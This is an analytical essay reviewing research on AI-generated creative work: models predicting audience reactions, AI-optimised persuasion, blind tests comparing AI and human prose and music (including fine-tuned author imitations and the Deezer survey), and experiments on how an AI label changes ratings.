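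So the models were responding to what happened in the passage. They were much better at predicting whether readers would feel good or bad (valence) than whether they would feel stirred (arousal). Readers don't agree much about arousal themselves. A typical reader's arousal ratings correlated at only 0.27 with the average of everyone else's, compared with 0.52 for valence. If readers differ that much, no writer, human or AI, can predict the next reader's excitement very well. The models also predicted the pattern of readers' responses better than their size, much as GPT-4 had ranked messages well but exaggerated their effects.

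*From Joy to Fear* (Dahary, Edana and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which models estimate the strength of six emotions in pop lyrics, and their estimates are compared with the average of several people's ratings. Recognising the emotion in a lyric is easier than predicting how it will affect a listener, because a listener can see that a song is sad and feel nothing. Written lyrics also lack the tune, which may be what makes people cry.

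### AI judges of stories

Fein and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which of two stories readers preferred. They collected 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people answer the same prompt with short stories and other users vote for the ones they like. They asked models to pick the story in each pair with more votes.

Votes have some of the same problems as play counts. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was also newer. The more popular story was also longer in 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular. Without these precautions, the reward models they trained did worse, and some had mostly learned to score longer stories higher.

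The best general-purpose model Fein and colleagues tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters 73% of the time. Small reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs from the same forum agreed 78% of the time, but accuracy fell to 72% when reward models were trained to write out their reasons before deciding. The researchers also read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a surprising joke, while many losing ones felt dry. This is some evidence that a model can learn from votes to score surprising stories higher.

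In a harder test, Fein and colleagues had OpenAI's models write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to select the best and worst of each set. When 46 people in the United States and Britain compared the two, they chose the story rated best 57% of the time and the one rated worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs. By the formula for the two choruses, a split of 57 to 41 is a gap of only about 0.33, even though each pair contained the supposed best and worst of 64 stories.

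This drop has two possible explanations, and both are probably true to some extent. The reward model may have learned the tastes of Reddit users, who are more often male, educated and middle-aged, and those tastes didn't carry over to other readers. Stories by the same model may also be so alike that there is little reason to prefer one over another. The general-purpose judges date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but they would still need drafts that differ from each other.

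### From predicting a reaction to producing one

Even a weak judge is useful to a program that can write a dozen drafts in the time a person takes to write one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants gave their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

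In one part of the project, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted change. This added 2.3 points to the average change of opinion in open models. One small model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as a far larger model, a version of GPT-4o. More than a third of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

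So a program can use predictions of an audience's response to produce more of that response, whether or not it intends anything. But the models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and some prompts based on psychological techniques did worse than the simple instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A break-up song can't rely on checkable claims to win listeners over, so these results are better evidence that the method works in general than that it would work on lyrics.

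Comedy, like songwriting, depends on timing. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) divided clips of stand-up routines into short segments and had models continue them. By default, a model put a punchline in nearly every segment, whereas human comedians spent time on the setup. The model's pattern is what one would expect from a writer who tries to make each line as good as possible. A song with a hook in every line would have the same fault, because the verse needs to build up to the chorus.

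Li and colleagues tried to correct this with three models. The first, trained on human routines, predicts how funny the next segment should be, from 0 to 100. The second writes six versions of that segment. The third estimates how funny a reader would find each version, and the system keeps the one closest to the target. Across comedy and suspense stories, the method brought the rise and fall of readers' estimated responses 12–35% closer to that of human work. Including a human example in the writing model's prompt helped little or not at all.

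The same model estimates the laughs and scores the results, so the system's scores partly reflect how well it fits that model's estimates. Li and colleagues checked the model's scores against the judgments of 10 native English speakers and found broad agreement, though differences of less than 10 points meant little. They didn't ask people to compare the finished routines, because readers disagreed so widely that getting a reliable answer would have been too expensive. The study shows that models can copy the rhythm of a comedy routine better than they do by default, but nobody has shown that audiences laugh more.

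### The average listener and the person in the third row

Most of these successes are predictions about averages. Models are worse at predicting how one kind of person will differ from another. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where the size or direction of an effect depends on something else, such as who the person is. For example, it would be a main effect if sad songs comforted people in general. It would be an interaction if they comforted people whose partners had just left them but bored everyone else, which would be more useful for a lyricist to know.

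Predictions about a particular person are weaker still. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models that were given detailed information about real people and tried to answer as they would. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's answers, and their faults included stereotyping and too little individuality. In the persuasion experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added just 0.43 points.

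A correct average can hide such errors. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated groups of people discussing a foreign-policy decision. In five of six comparisons, the simulated groups moved in the same direction as the human ones. But Zhu and colleagues point out that two groups can show a similar average effect even when their members answer quite differently.

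Better training can reduce the problem. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people. In studies the model had not seen, this brought its predicted distribution of answers 26% closer to the human one. A streaming service has far more data on what each customer plays and skips, but this data records what people chose, not how the music made them feel.

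How much this matters depends on the job. Someone writing a summer hit and a company supplying music to supermarkets both want to please the average listener. A woman writing a song for her sister's wedding doesn't care about the average listener, and over thirty years she has learned things about her sister that aren't in any prompt.

### Raters, fans and live audiences

The people who supply the judgments are seldom the fans who buy the records. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a collection of writing preferences from 11 professional evaluators, who spent eight hours learning to apply a common set of standards and then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. This training makes their scores more consistent, but it removes some of the differences between readers, and fans don't have it. Fans also hear a new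 song in light of the singer's last one, which a rater comparing two anonymous choruses can't do.

Popularity records what people do with a song, but it also depends on promotion, timing and the singer's fame. A model that predicted plays perfectly might therefore have learned mostly about marketing, which would not help with writing a song. Researchers have tried to predict hits from sound, lyrics and social media discussion, with enough difficulty that a 2008 conference paper was titled "Hit song science is not yet a science". The work has continued, and *APEX* (2026) extends it to AI-generated music.

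Performers can also learn from how an audience reacts during a show. A comedian who hears silence can drop the next joke, and a band can repeat a chorus when people sing along. Results from Hackenburg and colleagues give some idea of how much live feedback helps. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written, and the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Some of the difference may come from the extra time and material in a conversation, but part of it probably comes from the chance to answer what the person has just said.

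Models can use live feedback when it comes as text, but a music generator that writes a song from a prompt gets none until the user comments on the result. A human songwriter working alone doesn't hear the audience either, and a recording can't respond to its listeners no matter who made it. The lack of live feedback therefore protects concert performers and comedians from replacement much more than it protects recording artists. The songwriter's main advantage is that she may have played an early version in a bar and seen where the audience lost interest.

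### Many users with the same model

A model that predicts the average response well can still reduce variety when millions of people use it. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measured this with ideas for products that college students could buy for less than $50. People said they were more likely to buy the AI ideas than the human ones, and an AI idea was seven times more likely to rank in the top 10%. Better sales pitches didn't explain the advantage. But the AI ideas were less novel and more similar to each other, and the researchers found the same lack of variety in every earlier study they reanalysed.

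The same thing could happen with song lyrics as with products. If a rater comparing two choruses prefers the one about an abandoned coat, the reward model gives that image a higher score, but her rating doesn't account for how repetitive the image would become across many songs. Each user could get a better chorus than he would have written himself, while listeners hear many songs with the same image. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that a similar lack of variety limited their own method. Choosing the best of a dozen replies helped less with the most heavily trained commercial models, possibly because those models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

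How much variety is lost depends on the language model and how it is used. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produce more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. They nearly reached the human level by combining models from different companies, giving the model different characters to play or constraints to work under, and using AI agents set up to explore different kinds of idea. Generating far more ideas also helped, and that costs almost nothing. A professional songwriter could use all of these methods in an afternoon, but they don't help someone who asks for one sad song and keeps the first result.

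## Blind tests: what readers and listeners choose when they do not know the maker

If AI writing is worse because nobody meant anything by it, readers should notice even when they don't know who or what wrote it. Researchers check this with blind tests. In some tests, people try to pick out the AI work, and in others they judge which work is better.

### Poems that readers got backwards

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people to tell AI poems from human ones. The participants were right 46.6% of the time. Max Read points out in his newsletter post *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people who saw no difference would have scored about 50%. These readers apparently noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery argued that non-experts liked the AI poems more because they were simpler and easier to follow, and mistook the difficulty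 of the human poems for machine incoherence.

The models in that experiment are well out of date, but readers preferred easy poems long before those models existed. In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the authors' names. According to a commenter on Read's essay, the students kept preferring the mediocre poems and dismissing the difficult ones as incoherent, though people had written all of them. An untrained reader who prefers an AI poem to a famous one might therefore have preferred an easy human poem too.

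### Imitating fifty authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) set AI a harder test by comparing its prose with that of trained writers. They recruited 28 people, nearly all of whom had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. The recruits wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang, Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. They were paid $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

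Each writer worked from 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage to recreate. For Ottessa Moshfegh, for instance, the summary described a narrator who keeps replaying footage of the September 11 attacks and watches a woman leap from the North Tower. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This method, called in-context prompting, steers a model with instructions and examples without changing the model itself.

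The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which does change the model, for 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. Then they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They excluded the test passage from the training.

The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers in the United States and Britain. Each judge saw a human version and an AI version of the same scene, in random order, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the version closer to its style. The judges made 10,920 choices in total.

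Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. Anything above 1 favours AI. These numbers are easy to misread. If $p$ is the share of choices that went to AI, then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2, \qquad p = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

The odds ratio here is the square of the odds in the vote, so it looks more dramatic than the vote itself. An odds ratio of 5.42 means odds of 2.33 to 1, or 70% of the vote.

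| Question | AI method | MFA readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | General readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Prompted | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Better written | Fine-tuned | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Closer to the author's style | Prompted | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The trained readers preferred human prose to prompted AI prose by almost three to one, while general readers leaned toward the AI prose. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its prose. The trained readers' preference was small on writing quality, with a statistical uncertainty range of 52% to 63%, but much clearer on style.

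General readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 when judging the quality of prompted text, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. The 57% in the table therefore reflects a slight lean among people with very different tastes or little patience for the task, rather than a consensus that the AI was better.

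### Clichés and what fine-tuning removed

Chakrabarty and colleagues think the trained readers' preference reversed because fine-tuning removed the habits that mark AI prose, especially its clichés. They ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and it flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more likely Pangram rated a prompted excerpt to be AI-written, the less often trained readers chose it. General readers were no less likely to choose such excerpts.

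This explanation is probably right, but it accounts for only a small part of the effect. In the prompted condition, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices. The three stylistic features the researchers measured together accounted for about a quarter, so they have yet to identify most of what put these readers off. In the fine-tuned texts, the share due to clichés fell to 1.3%, too little to distinguish from zero.

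Still, the result fits how these models work. Fine-tuning on Atwood makes a phrase she might use likelier than a phrase anyone might use. It didn't take much text, either. Authors with many books did not get better imitations than authors with few. In 28 of the 30 cases, readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing for quality more than half the time, and in 21 the lead was statistically significant. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though somebody would still have to shape the model's raw text into a book.

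### Why the judges chose as they did

A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), examined the reasons that judges gave. It appears to use the same writers, excerpts and expert votes, and adds 131 lay judges, so it is not an independent replication. It counted each pair by majority vote, which makes a lead look larger. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs when the AI worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% after fine-tuning. Lay judges preferred the AI excerpt in 56% of pairs when it worked from a prompt and 68.9% after fine-tuning.

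Lay judges mostly favored writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", though Wallace's own style is famous for very long sentences. Experts wrote more (126 words on average, against 79) and quoted particular lines. They cared about the narrator's point of view and concrete images, and they objected when a passage explained what its characters' actions had already made clear.

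Experts and lay judges sometimes liked the same version. In one pair, an MFA writer and a fine-tuned model each imitated Marilynne Robinson in a passage about craving a berry and missing someone called Sylvie. The human writer began by wondering about the difference between craving and fulfilment, and kept a chatty, uncertain voice throughout. The model's version had the rhythm of a sermon, with a sentence that begins "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking" and continues in the same pattern. An expert singled out that sentence for its repeated structure, while a lay judge called the version "very poetic" and quoted a different line. Both versions include the berry, Sylvie and a statue of a woman compared with Lot's wife because these details came from the summary of Robinson's passage.

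Chakrabarty then interviewed 21 of the writers, each of whom had first received a list of 15 pairs that AI had won. In ten, a judge had preferred AI to the writer's own work, and in the other five the writer had preferred AI to a colleague's. One writer reported being "pretty horrified". Another, who had been proud of an imitation of Roxane Gay, began to doubt "my own grasp over language". A third, who had perhaps been "looking primarily for just readability", worried about having passed over something stranger and newer. These reactions are a good record of how it feels to lose such a contest but a poor guide to how often writers lose, because the list left out every pair that a human had won.

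Some of the writers responded with claims about the value of writing that a blind test could not check. One distinguished writing for money from writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which AI eliminates by skipping the work. Another expected novelists to survive because readers like a book to have a name attached.

### How far the study reaches

The contest tested only part of what literary writing involves. Nobody had to invent a scene or sustain a plot, because the summary supplied the events and the excerpt stopped at 450 words. The human competitors were also imitating other authors. Han Kang's own writing was not compared with a model's imitation of it because, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain, judges might have recognised her text or looked it up. A writer who has spent her career developing a distinctive voice may not do her best work when paid $75 to imitate Han Kang.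 One writer made a similar point in the interviews, describing the task as paid labour under time pressure.

The fine-tuned model had also trained on an author's complete works, while the writers had only 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered from their own reading, although they could choose which authors to imitate. A publisher can fairly use this comparison to judge which method produces the better imitation, but it is not a fair test of whether the model or the writers have more talent.

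The results for prompted models are the most relevant to ordinary users, who don't fine-tune anything. Trained readers preferred human prose to these models' writing by three to one, but all three models date from 2024, and the preference may not hold for newer ones. Fine-tuning shows that it depended on habits that developers can remove, since GPT-4o lost heavily to the MFA writers when it was only prompted but beat them after it was fine-tuned.

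### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz, "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", that used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Readers chose the passage they preferred from each of five short pairs. More than 86,000 people took part, and the overall result was 54% for AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this as independent support for their own result.

The support is thinner than the number of readers suggests. A blog post, *Problems with AI prose*, lists the split for each pair:

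| Human passage | Share preferring Claude's version |
|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

These average 51%, perhaps because the blogger copied them down at a different time from the 54%. Either way, Claude's lead came from the Carl Sagan pair. In the other four pairs, readers slightly preferred the human passages, which got about 52% of the votes. A tie with McCarthy and Le Guin would still have surprised most people a few years earlier, but a quiz with five pairs can't support a general claim about who writes better. More readers wouldn't change that, because they would be voting on the same five pairs.

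How the passages were chosen and written is a further problem. mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, notes that Claude chose the human passages. The *Times* had asked it to find a piece of strong writing and "craft its own version using its own voice". mleddy thought some of the human samples weren't especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them at once. Claude's versions also often changed the subject. Bishop's fish became a dead owl that two people bury near a fence, so a reader who preferred the owl may have been choosing the scene rather than the writing.

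In *Problems with AI prose*, a blogger who chose the human passage every time went through the pairs to explain why. McCarthy's judge says that asking what men think of war is like asking what they think of stone. The comparison works in several ways, because stone lasts, was here before people and is unaffected by their opinions. Claude's passage, in which a boy asks his grandfather why a church has no roof, makes no comparison. In the Le Guin pair, the human line was "To light a candle is to cast a shadow", while Claude illustrated its claim that every remedy has a cost with "A fever brought down will rise again somewhere". The blogger objected that this illustrates the claim no better than a game of Whac-a-Mole shows that mallets produce moles. A commenter disagreed about the Mantel pair and found three layers of meaning in Claude's lines about a letter with three meanings.

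The blogger's criticisms are mostly fair, but about half of the people who took the quiz either missed these faults or didn't mind them. Most readers don't analyze paragraphs closely, and much of what they buy doesn't require it.

### Whether people choose the better text or the more human one

Read calls the quiz a "deeply defective experiment", but he doesn't deny its result. Most people want to prefer human writing, and experiments that vary the label support this. Read suggests that readers in a quiz therefore guess which passage is human and then prefer that one, but their rules of thumb are often wrong, so they choose the AI passage by mistake.

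The idea fits the *Times* quiz well, because everyone knew from its title that one passage in each pair came from AI. It fits the lay judges in the imitation study less well, because nobody told them which texts were which, and they mostly explained their choices by flow and clarity, which are ordinary reasons to like a paragraph. It is harder to tell whether the idea fits the trained readers. They disliked the same texts that Pangram flagged, and a reader who thinks "this sounds like ChatGPT" may not be able to separate that thought from her opinion of the prose.

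If Read is even partly right, blind preferences will change as readers learn what AI sounds like. He points out that people on social media have already turned against the em dash, which was acceptable until chatbots began using it so often. Clumsy sentences might become fashionable as evidence of a human author, at least until models learn to imitate them.

Read also argues that a blind quiz repeats almost exactly the kind of comparison that preference tuning trains models to win. Models should therefore do better on these quizzes than at things nobody tuned them for, such as writing a book that someone still remembers ten years later.

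### Telling Suno songs from human songs

Music tests have mostly asked listeners to identify the AI song. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. This avoids a common weakness, since researchers who generate the AI songs themselves can control how good they are. The human songs came from independent artists in a 2019 collection, which predates Suno.

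The experiment, run from a Brazilian university, was a crossover trial, in which every participant goes through every condition. Each listener heard two pairs of songs matched at random and two pairs that sounded alike according to software. To check that people were paying attention, a fifth pair set the opening of Beethoven's Fifth against an AI song that begins with a line about not being a human song. The researchers counted only people who knew the Beethoven, got that pair right, and had never heard any of the other songs. That left 308 of the 653 who had logged in.

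For each pair, listeners could say that the first song was AI, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't tell. They named just one song as AI in 57% of their answers. On random pairs, those answers were right 53% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. They were right 66% of the time on similar pairs, and 75% on similar pairs with lyrics.

Similar songs were easier to tell apart, probably because a strange voice stands out when a listener compares two similar pop songs. A listener who compares a metal song with a pop song hears dozens of differences and can't know which of them come from the maker. But there were only ten similar pairs, which the researchers picked by hand from the closest matches. When they allowed for some pairs being easier than others, the evidence that similarity itself made the difference became weak (p = 0.10). It is safest to conclude that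 people could hear the AI in some of these songs and not in others.

Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years or already knew about AI music did better, and older listeners did worse. In their comments, people who got the answer right tended to mention the singing, the sound or the production. One heard "the air in the microphone" on the letters p and b and took it as a sign of a real singer.

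Longreads' *AI Is Coming for Music Too* (2025) describes a less formal test at *MIT Technology Review*. James O'Donnell generated a song in each of 12 genres, found similar human songs and asked his newsroom colleagues to tell which were which. They averaged 46% correct, and in a few genres, especially instrumental ones, they were wrong more often than right. That fits the Brazilian comments, because an instrumental has no singer whose voice could reveal that it is AI-generated.

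All of this evidence has aged. Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?* noted that Suno had already released a more advanced model by the time the Brazilian results came out, and Suno's models have advanced further since. The cues that helped listeners were mostly faults in the sound, which developers are good at fixing.

### Liking the AI song more

Grötschla and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, which Figueiredo and colleagues summarise, found that listeners preferred AI songs to human ones overall. The human songs came from the same collection of independent artists. The researchers used each song's descriptive tags to generate a counterpart with various commercial and open-source models, then played both to listeners and asked which they preferred.

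Together with the Brazilian trial, this result suggests that listeners may be able to hear that a song is AI and still like it. The two studies used different AI songs and different people, so nobody has shown that the same listener does both. The human songs came from independent artists who share their music in an open collection, often without a studio budget. A service that produces clean, balanced recordings has an advantage over them that has little to do with composition. Lerch and colleagues warned that inexperienced listeners can mistake a clean recording for a good piece. The benchmark is weak evidence of how AI would do against a hit record, but the comparison is relevant to most working musicians, who don't make hit records.

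### The claim that 97% of people can't tell

The most widely repeated figure about AI music comes from the French streaming service Deezer (2025). In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three tracks, two fully AI-generated and one real, to 9,000 adults in eight countries. Deezer announced that 97% of people "couldn't tell the difference".

The journalist Terrence O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, found out that Deezer's 97% included everyone who misclassified any of the three tracks, even those who got two right. Under this strict rule, a listener who classifies 70% of tracks correctly would get all three right only 34% of the time ($0.7^3 = 0.343$), so Deezer would usually report that she couldn't tell the difference.

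The rule doesn't explain the result, though. Someone guessing at random on each track would get all three right one time in eight, or 12.5%. Among 9,000 people, that would mean about 1,125 perfect scores, but Deezer's listeners got roughly 270, about a quarter as many. Something must have pushed the listeners towards wrong answers.

One possible explanation is the form of the question. Deezer did not say in its announcement whether people could answer "don't know". If they could, and that answer counted as a failure, someone choosing at random among three answers for each track would identify all three tracks correctly only 3.7% of the time ($1/27$), which is close to the actual result. In the Brazilian trial, which offered that option, people chose it in 7% of their answers.

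Another is that people were reluctant to call anything AI. Suppose that a listener hears no difference and calls each track AI with probability $q$. To succeed she has to say "AI" to both AI tracks and "human" to the real one, so her chance is

$$q^2(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.19$ this comes to about 3%. Such a listener would still be right about 40% of single tracks, because she calls most tracks real and so usually gets the real one right. O'Brien played Deezer's three tracks to ten people, with similar results. One person got all three right, and 43% of the single judgements were correct. Ten people are too few to prove anything, but several said they thought one AI song was so terrible, and so obviously AI, that it had to be a trap, so they answered that it was real.

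That points to a third explanation, which is compatible with the others. A single misleading song could have produced the low success rate, because everybody heard the same three tracks. If people did no better than chance on two of them and only 12% classified the third correctly, 3% would get all three right. Three songs are too few to represent AI music, even with nine thousand listeners.

So the survey doesn't show that 97% of people can't hear the difference, and some of them may have heard it but second-guessed themselves. Deezer also has an interest in the alarming version, since it advertises itself as the only streaming service that detects and labels AI music, and listeners who could tell for themselves would need labels less. The Brazilian data show how much the result depends on the scoring. Figueiredo and colleagues found that people who named one song were right 60% of the time,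 but only 34% of all answers were right when "both", "neither" and "can't tell" were included. The same data could have been reported as two thirds of answers being wrong.

### Lyrics without the singer

None of these tests isolates the words of a song. In the Brazilian trial, listeners often mentioned lyrics and tended to take nonsense as a sign of AI, but correct answers were associated with comments on vocals, sound and production. Lyrics were an unreliable clue because the Reddit posts from which the researchers drew their AI songs included some that users had marked as having human-written lyrics. A listener who judged such a song to be human-made because of its lyrics would have been marked wrong.

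In a blind test, people could read lyrics on paper, but this would put good songwriters at a disadvantage because their lines often look flat without the tune. A better test would have the same singer record human and AI lyrics to the same melody. If the singer were Taylor Swift and the listeners were her fans, this would also come close to testing the guess that they might still feel a connection if she sang words from ChatGPT.

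Until then, the prose results are the nearest guide, and they are not encouraging for lyricists. People who buy pop songs resemble the 516 general readers more than the 28 writers. The general readers didn't mind the usual traits of AI writing even in a literary excerpt, where they had only the words to judge. Listeners probably mind a cliché even less in a chorus, where a good voice can make up for it.

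### From a blind choice to a real one

Blind tests are a good way to examine the argument that AI can't move an audience because it doesn't intend to. The prompted and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o did not differ in intention, yet trained readers chose AI 27% of the time when it worked from a prompt and 58% of the time after fine-tuning. Intention therefore can't be what they found missing in the prompted excerpts. A defender of the argument can reply, correctly, that fine-tuning brought the model's writing closer to that of authors who did mean something. But they would then have to concede that imitation can be enough to win over an expert.

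Winning a comparison of short passages is still far from replacing an author. Mauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, objects that he doesn't go to a bookshop to buy a paragraph of Han Kang. He says that lay readers in the imitation study strongly preferred human writing to prompted AI text, but they actually leaned towards the AI text. He also doubts that AI could sustain a plot for a whole novel, though he admits that he hasn't experimented enough to know. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought it was only a matter of time, and pointed to companies that already help people assemble whole books from short pieces. Mauk's main objection would still apply if they were right, because a style that is pleasant for 450 words may be wearying for 300 pages, and comparing short passages doesn't test for that.

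This objection applies less to music, because a song is short enough to test whole. But listeners in the Brazilian trial spent an average of just under three minutes on each pair of songs, and each song ran from a minute and a half to four minutes, so most people can't have heard both to the end.

The blind test by Chakrabarty and colleagues can't establish that AI threatens famous writers, because it hid the writers' names and didn't include the famous writers' own prose. It shows that readers can prefer a fine-tuned model's writing to that of a talented but unknown writer. This is much closer to the view of Judge Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by authors whose books Meta had used to train its models. Chhabria thought AI books were unlikely to take many sales from famous writers and more likely to crowd out unknown ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues respond that famous writers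 are at risk too, because readers preferred AI imitations of them. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether this preference would survive if readers knew AI had written the text, but add that AI books might sell anyway if they were cheap enough.

One angry commenter on Read's essay compared blind tests to serving people antifreeze, which tastes sweet, and then announcing that they prefer it to water. The comparison is unfair because AI songs don't poison anyone. But if a listener would refuse a song once she knew AI had made it, liking it in a blind test doesn't mean she would choose it from an honest seller, who would tell her.

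People take part in blind tests every day without knowing it, for example when a café plays AI background music or when they let a playlist run while cooking. For this kind of listening, an AI track only has to be good enough that nobody asks who made it. Software could pass a blind test decades ago. According to Scientific American, an audience in 1997 heard a pianist play a piece by David Cope's composing program and one by Bach, and took the program's piece for the real Bach. Few composers lost their jobs as a result, but a pianist had to perform the program's piece, while Suno produces finished recordings without a performer.

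## What changes when people learn that AI made the work

Unlike blind tests, which compare different works and hide their makers, experiments on the effect of knowing the maker use the same song for everyone. Researchers tell a randomly chosen half of the listeners that a person composed it and the other half that AI did. Since only the label differs, it must be the cause of any reliable difference between the two groups' ratings. This difference is the label effect. If people value a song partly for the person behind it, the effect should be negative, meaning that listeners rate the song lower when told that AI composed it.

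### The AI composer bias

*AI composer bias* (Shank, Stefanik and colleagues, 2023) reported three studies that later experiments have built on. In the first, people rated electronic and classical excerpts, all by human composers, and guessed whether AI or a person had composed each one. They liked the music less when they thought it was by AI, and they suspected AI more often in electronic music. The researchers hadn't told anyone who the composer was, so suspecting AI may have made people like the music less, or they may have suspected AI because they already disliked the music.

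The second study assigned labels naming the composer to electronic music, and they made no difference to how much people liked it. Shank and colleagues thought this might be because electronic music already sounds like AI, so the third study used "human-sounding" classical excerpts. People liked these less when the label named AI as the composer.

Later results are just as mixed. In one experiment in ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), disclosing AI use in electronic dance music did not lower ratings of songs or playlists, with or without vocals. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* covers a similar result for pop. But Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, cite evidence of bias among people who play Irish folk music, a genre that prizes tradition. The label may matter most where listeners expect a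 human artist and care who it is. Stammer and colleagues found no differences between genres in their own experiment, but they had only about five tracks for each of 15 styles and could easily have missed a modest difference.

### The size of the effect

The largest body of evidence concerns pictures. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on what people perceived in a picture (six studies) and on their emotions and how they valued it (27 studies). It had a moderate effect on what they took the picture to mean (26 studies). The results varied a great deal even after de Rooij allowed for differences such as the viewers' age and the style of art, and he doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people see AI art. He also told PsyPost (*Bias against AI art is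 so deep*) that the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies. Someone who looks at a picture on a screen for a few seconds has little besides the label to judge it by, so gallery visitors may react less strongly.

Readers have reacted more consistently. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* puts the average drop at 6.2%. The researchers tried changing the story's point of view and describing the AI in more human terms, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. They think readers rate the writing lower because it seems less authentic, though beliefs about effort may also contribute.

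A drop of 6.2% would lower a story's score from 5 to about 4.7. That is enough to decide a close contest, but a somewhat better story could make up for it.

These experiments probably understate how much a famous artist would lose if people learned that AI made the work, because the human they credit is usually a stranger. "A person wrote this" gives people much less to care about than "Taylor Swift wrote this about her own break-up".

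### A penalty for AI or a bonus for soundtracks

Comparing two labels can't show whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them. Stammer and colleagues added a third group. They generated 76 instrumental tracks, half with Suno and half with Stable Audio. Each of 178 people heard 18 of the tracks and rated how much they liked each one from 1 to 5. One group knew AI had made the music. Another believed the tracks came from film soundtracks. The researchers told the third group to expect a mixture of human and AI music and asked them to judge each track for themselves.

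| What the researchers told listeners | Mean liking |
|---|---|
| The tracks come from film soundtracks | 3.15 |
| AI made the tracks | 2.87 |
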